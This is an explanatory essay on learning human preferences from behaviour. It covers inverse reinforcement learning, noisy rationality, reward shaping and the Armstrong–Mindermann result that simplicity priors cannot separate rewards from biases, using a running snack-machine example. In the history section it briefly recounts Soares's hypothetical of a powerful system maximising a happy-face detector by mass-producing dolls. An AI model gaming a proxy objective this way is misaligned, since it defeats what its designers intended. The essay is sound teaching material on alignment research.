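# Learning human preferences: explicit definitions, general capability and the Occam's razor problem

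## Explicit and general routes to learning what people want

Preference learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines that can work out what people want, usually so that the machines can help them get it. The evidence is what people do and say, such as the choices they make, the answers they give and when they try to switch the machine off. Researchers disagree about how to build such a machine. Some would write down a formal definition of preference and a procedure that computes a person's preferences from the evidence. Others would train a system to be good at many things and expect it to learn about preferences along the way, as it learns about chemistry or football.

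A small example illustrates most of the difficulty. Ruth's office has a snack machine that sells fruit and crisps, and she buys something when she arrives and again before she goes home. Every time anyone has watched, she has taken fruit in the morning and crisps in the evening. Her employer now wants a machine that has her snack ready when she walks up. She may like fruit early and crisps late, in which case the machine should give her crisps in the evening. Or she may prefer fruit every time but give in to crisps when she is tired, in which case a helpful machine would give her fruit.

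### Ruth's choices in formal terms

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, provide a vocabulary that fits the case. A *policy* is a full account of what an agent does in every situation. Ruth's has two lines: morning, fruit; evening, crisps. A *reward function* gives each situation and action a number, and represents what the agent wants. Between the two stands the *planner*, a map from reward functions to policies, which holds all of the agent's rationality and all of her biases. One planner and one reward function that together produce a given policy make up a *planner-reward pair*. The two stories about Ruth are two such pairs:

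| | Ruth likes crisps late in the day | Ruth gives in when tired |
|---|---|---|
| Morning reward | fruit 1, crisps 0 | fruit 1, crisps 0 |
| Evening reward | fruit 0, crisps 1 | fruit 1, crisps 0 |
| Planner | always takes the snack with the higher reward | takes the snack with the higher reward in the morning, and crisps in the evening whatever the rewards |
| Resulting policy | fruit, then crisps | fruit, then crisps |
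| Regret per day | 0 | 1 |

*Regret* is how much worse a policy does than the best possible policy, as measured by a given reward function. If Ruth likes crisps in the evening, her habit earns 2 a day, the most possible, so its regret is 0. If she wants fruit, the habit earns 1 a day when it could have earned 2, so its regret is 1. The new machine has no safe default, because choosing crisps in the evening has a regret of 1 a day if she wanted fruit, and choosing fruit has the same regret if she wanted crisps. Watching her for another year won't help, because both pairs predict exactly the same purchases. A reward function is *identifiable* when enough data would fix it uniquely, and Ruth's is not (Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this).

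Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The simplest version assumes that people choose perfectly, so the reward function must assign each chosen option at least as much reward as every alternative. On that assumption, we would conclude from Ruth's evenings that she prefers crisps.

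Since people plainly do not choose perfectly, much of the work on IRL assumes *noisy rationality* instead: people choose better options more often, with random errors. The usual formula is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

where the sign ∝ means "is proportional to" and β stands for how reliably the person picks what is better for her. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows without limit, the person takes the best option every time. Suppose fruit is worth 1 more to Ruth than crisps. With β = 1 she would still take crisps about 27% of the time, and with β = 5 less than 1% of the time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one justification for the exponential form. It is the least committal distribution (in technical terms, the one with maximum entropy) for an agent whose choices come, on average, within a fixed margin of the best available. A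 wider margin means a lower β.

The formula does badly with Ruth if she is giving in. Take β = 1 and two hypotheses that start out equally likely: in the evening she values crisps 1 more than fruit, or fruit 1 more than crisps. Every evening bag of crisps multiplies the odds in favour of crisps by about 2.7, so after ten evenings they are roughly 22,000 to 1. Lowering β only slows this down; at β = 0.1 the same odds take a hundred evenings. Noisy rationality treats slips as random, but Ruth's come every day at six o'clock. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same complaint more generally, that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference. This is a case of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed model of how people choose and how they actually choose.

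The machine cannot learn β from choices alone. The formula multiplies β by value, so doubling every value and halving β gives the same probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires some reward function known in advance, for calibration. Estimating β seems worthwhile where researchers can do it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is particularly harmful, and that a fitted β can approximate many known systematic biases. In Ruth's case, a β near zero for evenings would stop the machine from becoming wrongly confident about crisps, but somebody would have to tell it that her evening choices are less reliable than her morning ones. Behaviour alone cannot supply this *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what counts as a preference or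 a mistake.

When several hypotheses fit the data, it is natural to favour the simplest. Simplicity can be formally measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a chosen programming language. Forty of Ruth's snacks have low complexity, because a program need only print "fruit, crisps" twenty times. For forty snacks chosen by coin toss, the program would usually have to spell out the whole list. A *simplicity prior* is a starting probability that favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions, for instance by halving the probability with each extra bit. The choice of language affects the length, but for any two languages the lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object.

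A simplicity prior over planner-reward pairs may fail to pick out the sensible account of Ruth's behaviour, because it also favours *degenerate pairs*. In one such pair, the planner takes fruit in the morning and crisps in the evening whatever the rewards are, and the reward function is zero everywhere. Someone can build this pair mechanically from her policy, and it reproduces her behaviour without revealing anything useful about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such pairs are among the simplest available, though how widely this result applies is still disputed.

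### Two designs

An *explicit preference learner* uses a designed procedure to compute a person's preferences from a formal definition or a stated model of human choice. In the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, programmers write down the set of options the person chose from, a rule that connects each option to an outcome, the noisy-rationality formula with its β, and a prior over reward functions. The system then learns the reward function. So before any data arrive, the code defines Ruth's preference as whatever reward function best explains her choices under the stated model.

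The scheme covers more than purchases. When somebody switches a robot off, Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice of "stop here" over "carry on", and use the same formula to infer reward from it. They warn that programmers can get the set of options wrong, because nobody observes it directly. If the office machine sells out of fruit by four o'clock, Ruth's buying crisps that evening is no evidence that she prefers them to fruit, but a learner whose code lists both snacks will confidently conclude that she does. A deeper worry is that a reward function is the wrong sort of object to look for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that human motivation does not reduce entirely to preferences or utility functions, and that richer models would have to include people's reasons for acting. Ruth, for example, may be avoiding crisps because she promised her doctor that she would.

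A *general learner* is a system that is trained for broad capability and models human preferences as one subject among many. Its programmers choose a network, a broad training objective such as predicting the next word of a text, and a great deal of data, but they write no code that mentions preference. The system learns about tiredness, diets, office life and the things people say the next morning about what they ate the night before. "Preference" gets its meaning from how people use words like "want" and "give in" in the training data, and from whatever question someone later asks the system. A general learner could also use an email in which Ruth says that she is trying to cut down on salt. The explicit learner could use that email only if a programmer had written a way to represent it.

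Arguments for the general route often draw on the history of image recognition. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, researchers spent a long time designing features by hand, but finally succeeded with much bigger models, more computing power and almost no hand-designed features. The essay applies this "bitter lesson" to Armstrong's later proposal for synthesising a person's preferences, which its author finds too much like a list of human-designed parts. But the author also doubts that training for prediction alone would lead a system to categorise the world as people do.

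Many working systems fall between these two designs. An obvious example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for shaping language models. People compare pairs of outputs, and a network called a *reward model* learns from their comparisons to score the AI's outputs. The reward model usually starts as a general language model. Developers then fit it to the comparisons using the noisy-rationality formula, commonly with β fixed at 1.

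Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go a step further and let a language model adjust β. For each comparison the language model estimates the probability, D, that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the system then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which suspicion starts to count heavily and k fixes how sharply β falls around it. With the illustrative values k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of about 0.98, and a choice with D = 0.9 gets about 0.02. They tested the method on two datasets of questions designed to provoke biases, with labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The models that came out were significantly less likely to prefer biased answers than models trained without the adjustment. The labels were simulations, so the test leaves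 open how the method copes with real annotators.

Even here, people supplied the standard for what counts as a mistake. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ on validation data with known right answers, and used twenty annotated examples of each bias to correct cases where the language model's judgements pointed the wrong way. The method also discards suspect choices rather than reversing them. If the language model attributed Ruth's evening crisps to tiredness, ten evenings of them would barely change the odds, leaving the machine with almost no evidence of what she wants at six o'clock.

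### How the question took shape

IRL goes back to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. Researchers later discussed using it to give very capable machines their goals, and *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) is an early example. Soares, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, argued that nobody can write human goals down by hand. One of his examples was a 2001 proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices and then have a powerful system maximise what it detects. The easiest way to do this would be to mass-produce animatronic dolls. As remedies, he considered a system that learns from outcomes people have labelled good or bad, and one that builds a detailed model of the world, with a marked part representing its operator, and applies explicit rules to extract preferences from that part. The second design already mixes the explicit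 and general routes. Soares added that a system clever enough to understand what people intended would not necessarily pursue it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's paper followed at the end of 2017, and in 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah began *Value Learning*, a sequence of essays by several people. Its opening essay, *What is ambitious value learning?*, uses that name for learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function (here, in effect, a reward function) so good that an AI maximising it does better for people than they could do for themselves. This last requirement makes the project ambitious. A machine that only imitated Ruth would hand her crisps every evening without needing to know why she takes them, but one that does better than she does has to know which of her choices are mistakes. In the discussion under the essay, Shah said he would argue that the project was difficult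 and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

By January 2020 researchers had become a little more hopeful. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* recalled that value learning had seemed very hard because there is no clear way to separate planning from values in behaviour. It then gave reasons for optimism, including that a merely adequate utility function might be enough, and that a system could remain uncertain and revise its view as it watched people. Another essay in the sequence, *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, had already described a limit to what uncertainty can achieve. Once a system has taken in all the evidence, it will maximise the average of the utility functions it still considers possible. That average is itself a single utility function, so the old problems return.

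### The two claims, and what "harder" means

This work led to two competing claims. The first is that a formal definition of preference is both under-determined, because behaviour fits many candidate definitions, and complex, because any definition people would accept contains a great deal of detail. Armstrong and Mindermann connect the complexity to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do without effort can be extremely hard to program. For example, a colleague who sees Ruth sigh as she opens the crisps understands at once but could not state the rule behind that understanding. The second claim is that general capability makes preferences easy to learn, because a system that learns everything else well will learn them too, from the same data and by the same methods.

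A system could learn what people want even if nobody can define it explicitly. Nobody can write a good definition of a cat in terms of pixels, yet networks learn to recognise cats, and Soares used this example in 2015 to argue that values might be learnable. The comparison is weakest at the labels. People agree about which pictures show cats, but when Ruth has her evening snack, somebody has to say what she really wanted, and Ruth may answer differently at nine in the morning and at six at night. Commenters under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* disagree about where this information would come from. Some hold that people must supply whatever singles out human values from everything else a system could learn, and that doing so will be hard and complicated. Others expect much of it to carry over from the system's other learning, and would have the system look for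 cases where its remaining hypotheses give different answers and ask people about those.

The explicit route can be called "harder" in three senses. The first is that designers have more to specify, and here the explicit route does look worse, since they must commit to a theory of Ruth's mistakes before the system sees any data. The second is that the system needs more data and computing. The general route needs far more of both. Ruth's explicit learner needs forty purchases and a laptop, while a general learner needs an enormous training run, although that run also supports every other task the system can do. The third is that the result is harder to check. An auditor can open the explicit learner, find β = 1, and see that it treats Ruth's evening choices as being as reliable as her morning ones, though this doesn't show whether the assumption is true of her. With a general learner, the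 auditor mostly has to ask questions and compare the answers with what people say, and good answers about Ruth would not guarantee that the machine gives her the right snack.

The theoretical arguments are almost all about specification. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer with perfect knowledge of the person's policy. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to put a person in any simulated situation with false memories of her life. A bigger training run alone will not solve a problem that remains under these assumptions. Advocates of the general route can accept this but reply that a real training run supplies more than Ruth's purchases, because human writing is full of other people's judgements about when someone has given in.

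## Why behaviour alone does not determine preferences

Suppose that Ruth never gives in. She looks ahead as far as she needs to and always does what is best for her, and everybody knows this. Even then, her behaviour does not determine a single reward function, although most of the remaining ambiguity either makes no difference or can be resolved by observing her more. The problem becomes serious when nobody knows how rational she is.

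### What a rational agent's behaviour leaves open

At lunchtime Ruth can stay at her desk or walk to the kitchen, where there is a bowl of fruit. Staying gives her a reward of 0. Walking gives −1, because she finds it a nuisance. Once in the kitchen, she can eat the fruit for a reward of 10 or leave without eating for 0, and lunch ends after either choice. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, here 0.9, so later rewards count for less. Walking and then eating is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is more than the 0 for staying, so she walks.

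Many other reward functions would also explain why Ruth goes to the kitchen. Doubling every reward doubles the value of every plan, and adding 3 to the reward at every step, including the idle steps after lunch, adds the same total to every plan, so neither changes which plan is best. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares such changes to counting in cents instead of dollars, and removes them by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. Observation still cannot rule out a reward function that gives everything the same reward, because it makes all behaviour, including Ruth's, equally good.

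*Shaping* is a less obvious change. Pick any number Φ for each state, called its potential, and add to the reward for each step

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

If the kitchen has a potential of 5 and everything else has 0, the reward for walking becomes −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, the reward for eating becomes 10 − 5 = 5, and the reward for leaving without eating drops to −5. Walking and eating is still worth 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8. Under these rewards, Ruth enjoys the walk, gets half as much from the fruit and hates to leave the kitchen without eating, but she behaves exactly as before.

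This works because the shaping terms cancel over a whole plan. The kitchen's potential comes in with a plus sign on the step that takes her there and with a minus sign, equally discounted, on the step that takes her away. The same happens for every state on her route except the one where she started. Writing s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states she passes through, the total is

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀).

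(If the plan never ends, the leftover term shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1.) All her plans start from the same place, so they all shift by the same amount and keep their order. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, shaping and the familiar changes of scale are the only safe changes to the rewards.

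Noise in Ruth's choices doesn't remove this freedom. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that plans ahead but chooses noisily, and they assume the observer knows exactly how noisy the choices are. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1, so the observer learns only n × (k − 1) independent numbers from watching the agent. That leaves one free number per state, which can be interpreted as how good it is to be there. Ruth's behaviour therefore doesn't show how much of an action's value to her is immediate and how much comes from what it allows her to get later. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods avoid the problem by tacitly treating the person as short-sighted. Such a method would infer from Ruth's daily trips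 to the kitchen that she likes walking.

Economists reached the same result earlier, in models that infer people's utility from sequences of choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar and shows that the economists' model and the noisy planner are mathematically the same. Magnac and Thesmar addressed the problem by treating the reward of one action in each state as known. In a classic application to bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, and the modeller supplied its cost. For Ruth, we might set the reward of going without a snack to 0 in every state, which determines all her other rewards. But if she hates leaving the kitchen hungry, those rewards will be wrong, and her choices at lunch won't reveal the error.

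### Watching the agent in several environments

A machine that acts in the same building as Ruth, with the same discount factor, can use either of her lunchtime reward functions, since both lead to the same plan. The plans can differ if the building or the discount factor changes. Suppose builders close the kitchen, so that the corridor just leads back to her desk. If walking earns −1, she will stay at her desk, and if it earns 3.5, she will spend her lunch hour walking in circles. Watching her during the building work would therefore show which reward function is hers. Watching her plan with a different discount factor would also work. With γ = 0.05, the walk to the kitchen is not worthwhile on the original rewards (−1 + 0.5 = −0.5) but is on the shaped ones. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, are enough to recover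 the reward function up to an added constant.

The answer changes if the reward for walking can depend on where the walk leads, because the shaping term can then adjust to the closed kitchen. A walk that ends at her desk earns −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1, so she stays put under both accounts. Changing the building cannot reveal this kind of shaping, but for the same reason the shaping does no harm as long as the discount factor stays the same.

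Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the experimenter has complete control over where each action leads. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between staying in one state and moving to another, many pairs at a time, and discards the rejected states until only the best is left. The experimenter finds the worst state the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty, so about twenty experiments are enough to estimate the rewards of a hundred states to within 0.01.

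Nobody has that much control over Ruth, and Amin and Singh acknowledge that their assumption is unrealistic. In their simulations, the experimenter could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Estimates from a single maze were poor. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the error on the worst square averaged more than 5.

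Recent work still starts from this picture. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) call IRL fundamentally ill-posed, note that as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, and study which environments a learner should choose. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tried. But they assume that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of noise, and their guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of this. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove guarantees that hold even if no reward function under consideration explains the behaviour. In that case, their method approaches the best-fitting reward function, which for Ruth's evenings may well be one in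 which she loves crisps.

### When nobody knows how rational she is

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption of rationality but otherwise make the observer's task as easy as possible. The observer already knows Ruth's whole policy and how her environment works, so it can predict her perfectly and would learn nothing more by watching her. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a policy assigns exactly one action to each state. A planner-reward pair is *compatible* with Ruth's policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces that policy. The observer must pick a good pair from the compatible ones.

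Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that behaviour puts no restriction on the reward function. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof is trivial, as they say, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Excluding planners that ignore their input would not solve the problem, because a planner that produces π from R and is perfectly rational for every other reward function would also prove the theorem.

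Counting the planners makes the problem clearer. Go back to the snack machine, and let each of Ruth's four rewards (fruit and crisps, morning and evening) be either −1 or 1. That gives 16 reward functions and 4 policies. A planner assigns one of the 4 policies to each of the 16 reward functions, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion. Now choose any reward function you like. Exactly a quarter of the planners turn it into "fruit, then crisps", whether it belongs to someone who loves crisps or to someone who loathes them. An observer who starts out with all planners equally likely, whatever the rewards, will therefore finish with the same opinion of Ruth's rewards that it had at the beginning. To learn anything, it has to find some planners more plausible than others before it looks at her behaviour. (Favouring the simple ones is the obvious idea, and the next section takes it up.)

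More environments helped with a rational Ruth because the observer knew how she would turn rewards into actions in each of them. Without that knowledge, the observer may learn nothing about her rewards from a new environment. Suppose the employer moves the crisps to the basement, and Ruth goes down for them every evening. She may be rational and find the crisps worth the stairs, or she may be giving in to a craving strong enough to get her down there. The observer can always adjust both explanations to fit her behaviour in a new building, because all the buildings can be treated as a single large environment whose state includes which building she is in. Her behaviour across all of them is then one policy, and the theorem applies to it as before.

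In their abstract, Armstrong and Mindermann state flatly that observing an agent in enough environments cannot resolve this ambiguity. In the body of the paper, they claim only that it will not *necessarily* do so, which leaves room for exceptions. If the observer may assume that Ruth's weakness works the same way everywhere, for instance that it occurs only after five o'clock, new environments become informative again. But that is an assumption about the planner, like those built into models of particular biases, and the observer did not get it from her behaviour.

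Asking Ruth what she wants does not avoid the theorem either. Her answers are part of her policy, and every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the answer "I wish I'd had the fruit". To believe her, the observer has to assume that people mostly say what they want. I think almost everyone would accept this assumption, but the observer still has to make it in addition to observing her behaviour.

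### What the ambiguity can cost

An observer that cannot find Ruth's reward function also has no policy guaranteed to do well whatever she wants. For any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for an agent that sees its rewards through a faulty channel, such as a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result here, arguing that knowing nothing about the reward function is like seeing it through a channel with unlimited faults.

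The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest rewards any policy can get under R, and let G be the reward a given policy gets under R. The policy's regret under R is M − G. Under −R it gets −G and the best possible reward is −m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. If R is the reward function with the largest M − m, then M − m is the worst regret possible, and the given policy's regret is at least half of that under either R or −R.

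For the snack machine, let the snack Ruth wants be worth 1 each time and the other one −1. Each wrong snack adds 2 to the regret, so with two choices a day the worst possible regret is 4. The table gives the daily regret of three policies for the new machine.

| What Ruth wants | Always give fruit | Give what she used to take | Flip a coin each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit both times | 0 | 2 | 2 |
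| Fruit, then crisps | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Crisps both times | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Crisps, then fruit | 2 | 4 | 2 |

"Always give fruit" has a regret of 0 if she wants fruit both times, 2 if she wants what she takes, and the maximum of 4 if she wants crisps both times. Copying her has the maximum regret if she wants the opposite of what she takes. The coin earns 0 a day on average, when the best possible is 2, so its regret is 2 in every row. Milder preferences would only lower that regret. The coin's worst case is therefore half of the maximum, and by the theorem nothing can do better. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem and an equally small example, in which an agent can do no better than alternate between two states, which loses half of the attainable value.

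Randomness is essential here, because any deterministic policy that always has an alternative can reach the maximum regret if the person hates every action it takes and loves all the others. Everitt and colleagues allow random policies, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann define policies as deterministic. Even a random policy's worst-case regret rises with more options. If Ruth wants only one of the ten snacks in the machine, choosing at random has 90% of the maximum regret, and no other policy has a better worst case. This is closer to the "near-maximal" regret that Armstrong and Mindermann mention in their introduction than to the half in the theorem.

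The worst cases in the table come from rows that nobody believes, such as the one where Ruth wants crisps in the morning and fruit in the evening and gets it wrong both times. If all four rows are equally likely, each of the three policies has an average regret of 2, so her employer has no reason to prefer any of them. If only the first two rows are possible, and they are equally likely, giving fruit and copying her both average 1, while flipping the coin still averages 2. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how a sensible machine would perform, but it does show how much of the machine's success would come from ruling out the last two rows. Everyone rules them out without thinking, although Ruth's purchases do nothing to justify it.

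### The comparison with "is" and "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the *is-ought problem*, David Hume's argument that facts about how things are never alone imply a conclusion about how things ought to be. In their comparison, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". Getting from the "is" to the "ought" requires an extra premise in both cases.

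But what Ruth wants is a fact about Ruth, so the theorem describes an ordinary shortage of evidence. Someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 cannot work out what they are without learning something else about them. Evidence other than behaviour might likewise show whether tiredness changes what Ruth wants or only what she does. Hume's gap would remain even after someone had found the reward function, because "Ruth wants fruit in the evening" does not imply that she ought to have fruit or that the machine ought to provide it, and no extra fact would change that.

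Suppose we knew everything about Ruth's brain, and found that at six o'clock she had a strong craving for crisps and a resolution, made that morning, to eat fruit. Someone would still have to decide whether the craving is one of her preferences, and belongs in the reward function, or interferes with them, and belongs in the planner. Two people could agree on every fact about her brain and still disagree about this. Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions include both beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and standards for what counts as roughly rational. Evidence may bear on the beliefs, but it may never settle the standards. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share such assumptions, since they judge each other's lapses all the time and often agree.

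### What the agent believes

Ruth's beliefs also affect what she does. She may take crisps in the evening because she thinks the fruit has been in the machine since morning, and she may be wrong about that. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an AI agent's behaviour only partly determines its beliefs about the world. This holds even when the agent chooses optimally given its beliefs, the observer can see how well each outcome scores, and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer watches it.

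Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works in ordinary patients. Its developers now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that fit everything anyone has observed but lead to different treatment choices for the new patients. An observer can only work out that the AI's expected advantage for one treatment over the other lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. This range is narrower than the full scale, but it includes zero, so the observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose. Similarly, a label showing that the fruit arrived at four o'clock might change what Ruth buys, and nobody could have learned this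 from forty purchases made without the label.

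## The Occam's razor result and the dispute over it

An observer that starts by treating every planner as equally likely learns nothing about Ruth's rewards from watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a simplicity prior doesn't fix this, even though a preference for short explanations solves a similar problem in most of machine learning. They proved part of their case and left the rest as a conjecture, which has attracted most of the criticism.

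### Why simplicity usually helps

A *no-free-lunch theorem* is a proof that no learning method does better than any other when you average over every possible world. For example, suppose Ruth chooses fruit or crisps for each snack, and all 2⁴¹ possible sequences of forty-one snacks are equally likely. If she has alternated between the two for the first forty, only two sequences match her record, one ending in fruit and the other in crisps. Her next snack is equally likely to be either, so the pattern doesn't help predict it.

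With a simplicity prior, the record is strong evidence about the next snack. The prior makes the probability of a hypothesis proportional to 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its shortest program. A program that alternates forever is short. A program that alternates for forty snacks and then prints crisps has to include the number forty and an instruction for what happens next. If that takes ten extra bits, the odds on fruit are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. New evidence can still correct a wrong prediction. If Ruth does take crisps, her choice refutes the shorter hypothesis, and the longer one replaces it despite starting with a lower probability.

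People still disagree about how far learning theory justifies this preference for simplicity. Daniel Herrmann claims that methods favouring the most complex hypotheses would be just as efficient. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that he leaves out key elements of Occam algorithms, and they defend the algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical learning. But a defence based on good predictions does not obviously extend to Ruth's preferences. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already predicts her choices perfectly, so watching her choose more snacks cannot show that its account of what she wants is wrong.

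### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs mechanically from a policy π. In the *indifferent pair*, the planner produces π whatever reward function it receives, and the reward function is zero everywhere. In the *greedy pair*, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.

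The *double negative* reverses both parts of the greedy pair. For any planner p, the planner −p responds to a reward function R as p would respond to −R. The reversed greedy planner therefore takes the action with the lowest reward, and the reversed reward function gives −1 to whatever π does. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged.

A toy language makes it possible to compare lengths. It has seven words, and each takes 3 bits. FRUIT and CRISPS name the snacks: in a reward function they give that snack 1 and the other 0, and in a planner they mean "take this one whatever the rewards are". IF joins two expressions, one for the morning and one for the evening. HIGHEST and LOWEST are planners that take the snack with the highest or the lowest reward. MINUS reverses whatever follows it, and NOTHING is a reward of zero for everything. Here are the three pairs for Ruth's policy,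 together with the account on which she gives in when tired:

| Pair | Reward function | Planner | Length | Regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | NOTHING | IF FRUIT CRISPS | 12 bits | 0 |
| Greedy | IF FRUIT CRISPS | HIGHEST | 12 bits | 0 |
| Double negative | MINUS IF FRUIT CRISPS | LOWEST | 15 bits | 2 |
| Ruth gives in when tired | FRUIT | IF HIGHEST CRISPS | 12 bits | 1 |

(A footnote in the paper puts the regret of the double negative at −1 per step. By the paper's own definition it is +1, which makes 2 a day.)

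All four pairs produce fruit in the morning and crisps in the evening, but the new machine's behaviour would depend on which pair's reward function it maximised. With the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to give her anything in particular. With the greedy pair, it would copy her habit. With the double negative, it would give her crisps in the morning and fruit in the evening. With the pair in which she gives in when tired, it would give her fruit both times.

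The greedy pair is sensible for Ruth's two snacks, where it implies that she likes crisps late in the day. It is called degenerate because the same method, applied to her whole life, produces a reward function on which she wanted to miss her train, mistype her password and forget her sister's birthday, since she did all three.

The greedy pair and the giving-in pair use the same four words in this language, so they are equally long. They differ only in whether the evening exception goes into the reward function or the planner. The shortest pairs that produce Ruth's policy are 12 bits long, and there are eleven of them (leaving out pairs in which two snacks tie for her choice). She wants fruit both times in four of them and crisps both times in another four. In the remaining three, she wants what she takes, the opposite of what she takes, or nothing. The simplicity prior narrows the field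 to these eleven, but a machine that weighted them equally and maximised the average reward would have no reason to choose one snack over the other at any time of day.

### The two propositions

A toy language doesn't show how long these pairs are in a real language or for a real person's behaviour. The general proof turns any program for a compatible pair (p, R) into a program for a degenerate pair by adding a little code. Running the planner p on the reward function R gives the policy π. The indifferent pair combines a planner that always returns π with a zero reward function. The greedy pair combines the greedy planner with a reward function that checks whether an action is the one π would take. Reversing both parts of the greedy pair gives the double negative, and the same reversal works on any other pair.

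How much code this adds depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann write K(p, R) for the Kolmogorov complexity of a pair, and F₁ to F₄ for the four operations: making the indifferent pair, making the greedy pair, making the double negative, and reversing a pair directly. A language is *c-reasonable* if, for every pair and every one of these operations,

K(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K(p, R) ≤ c.

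None of the four lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits. This is plausible for ordinary languages. The greedy planner, for example, only needs to loop over the available actions and compare each with the best one so far.

Proposition 7 follows from applying these operations to the shortest pair compatible with Ruth's policy. F₁ turns that pair into the indifferent pair and adds at most c bits, so the indifferent pair is within c bits of the minimum length. The same argument with F₂ and F₃ covers the greedy pair and the double negative.

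Proposition 8 concerns reversing a pair (p, R) to get (−p, −R). If the original pair is compatible with a policy, so is the reversed pair, and F₄ guarantees that the reversed pair is at most c bits longer. Reversing it again gives back the original, so the original is also at most c bits longer than the reversed pair, and their lengths differ by at most c bits. This holds for every compatible pair, including the one people would judge a reasonable account of Ruth, which I will call the *intended pair*. Whatever she wants, there is an account of nearly the same length in which she wants the opposite and is terrible at getting it. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Rohin Shah agreed with his host, Daniel Filan, that a perfect optimiser looks exactly like a perfectly bad one with the opposite reward function, unless the observer makes further assumptions.

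### What a gap of a few bits means

Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable when their lengths differ by at most c bits, for some intuitively small c. Under a prior of 2^(−length), a gap of c bits means odds of 2^c to 1 in favor of the shorter pair. In the table, the double negative is 3 bits longer than the greedy pair, so the odds are 8 to 1 against it.

An observer updates those odds by multiplying them by the ratio of the probabilities that the two pairs gave to what Ruth did. Both pairs predicted it with certainty, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 8 to 1 however long the observer watches her. By contrast, the observer that assumed noisy rationality could become more confident with each bag of crisps, even if it was wrong.

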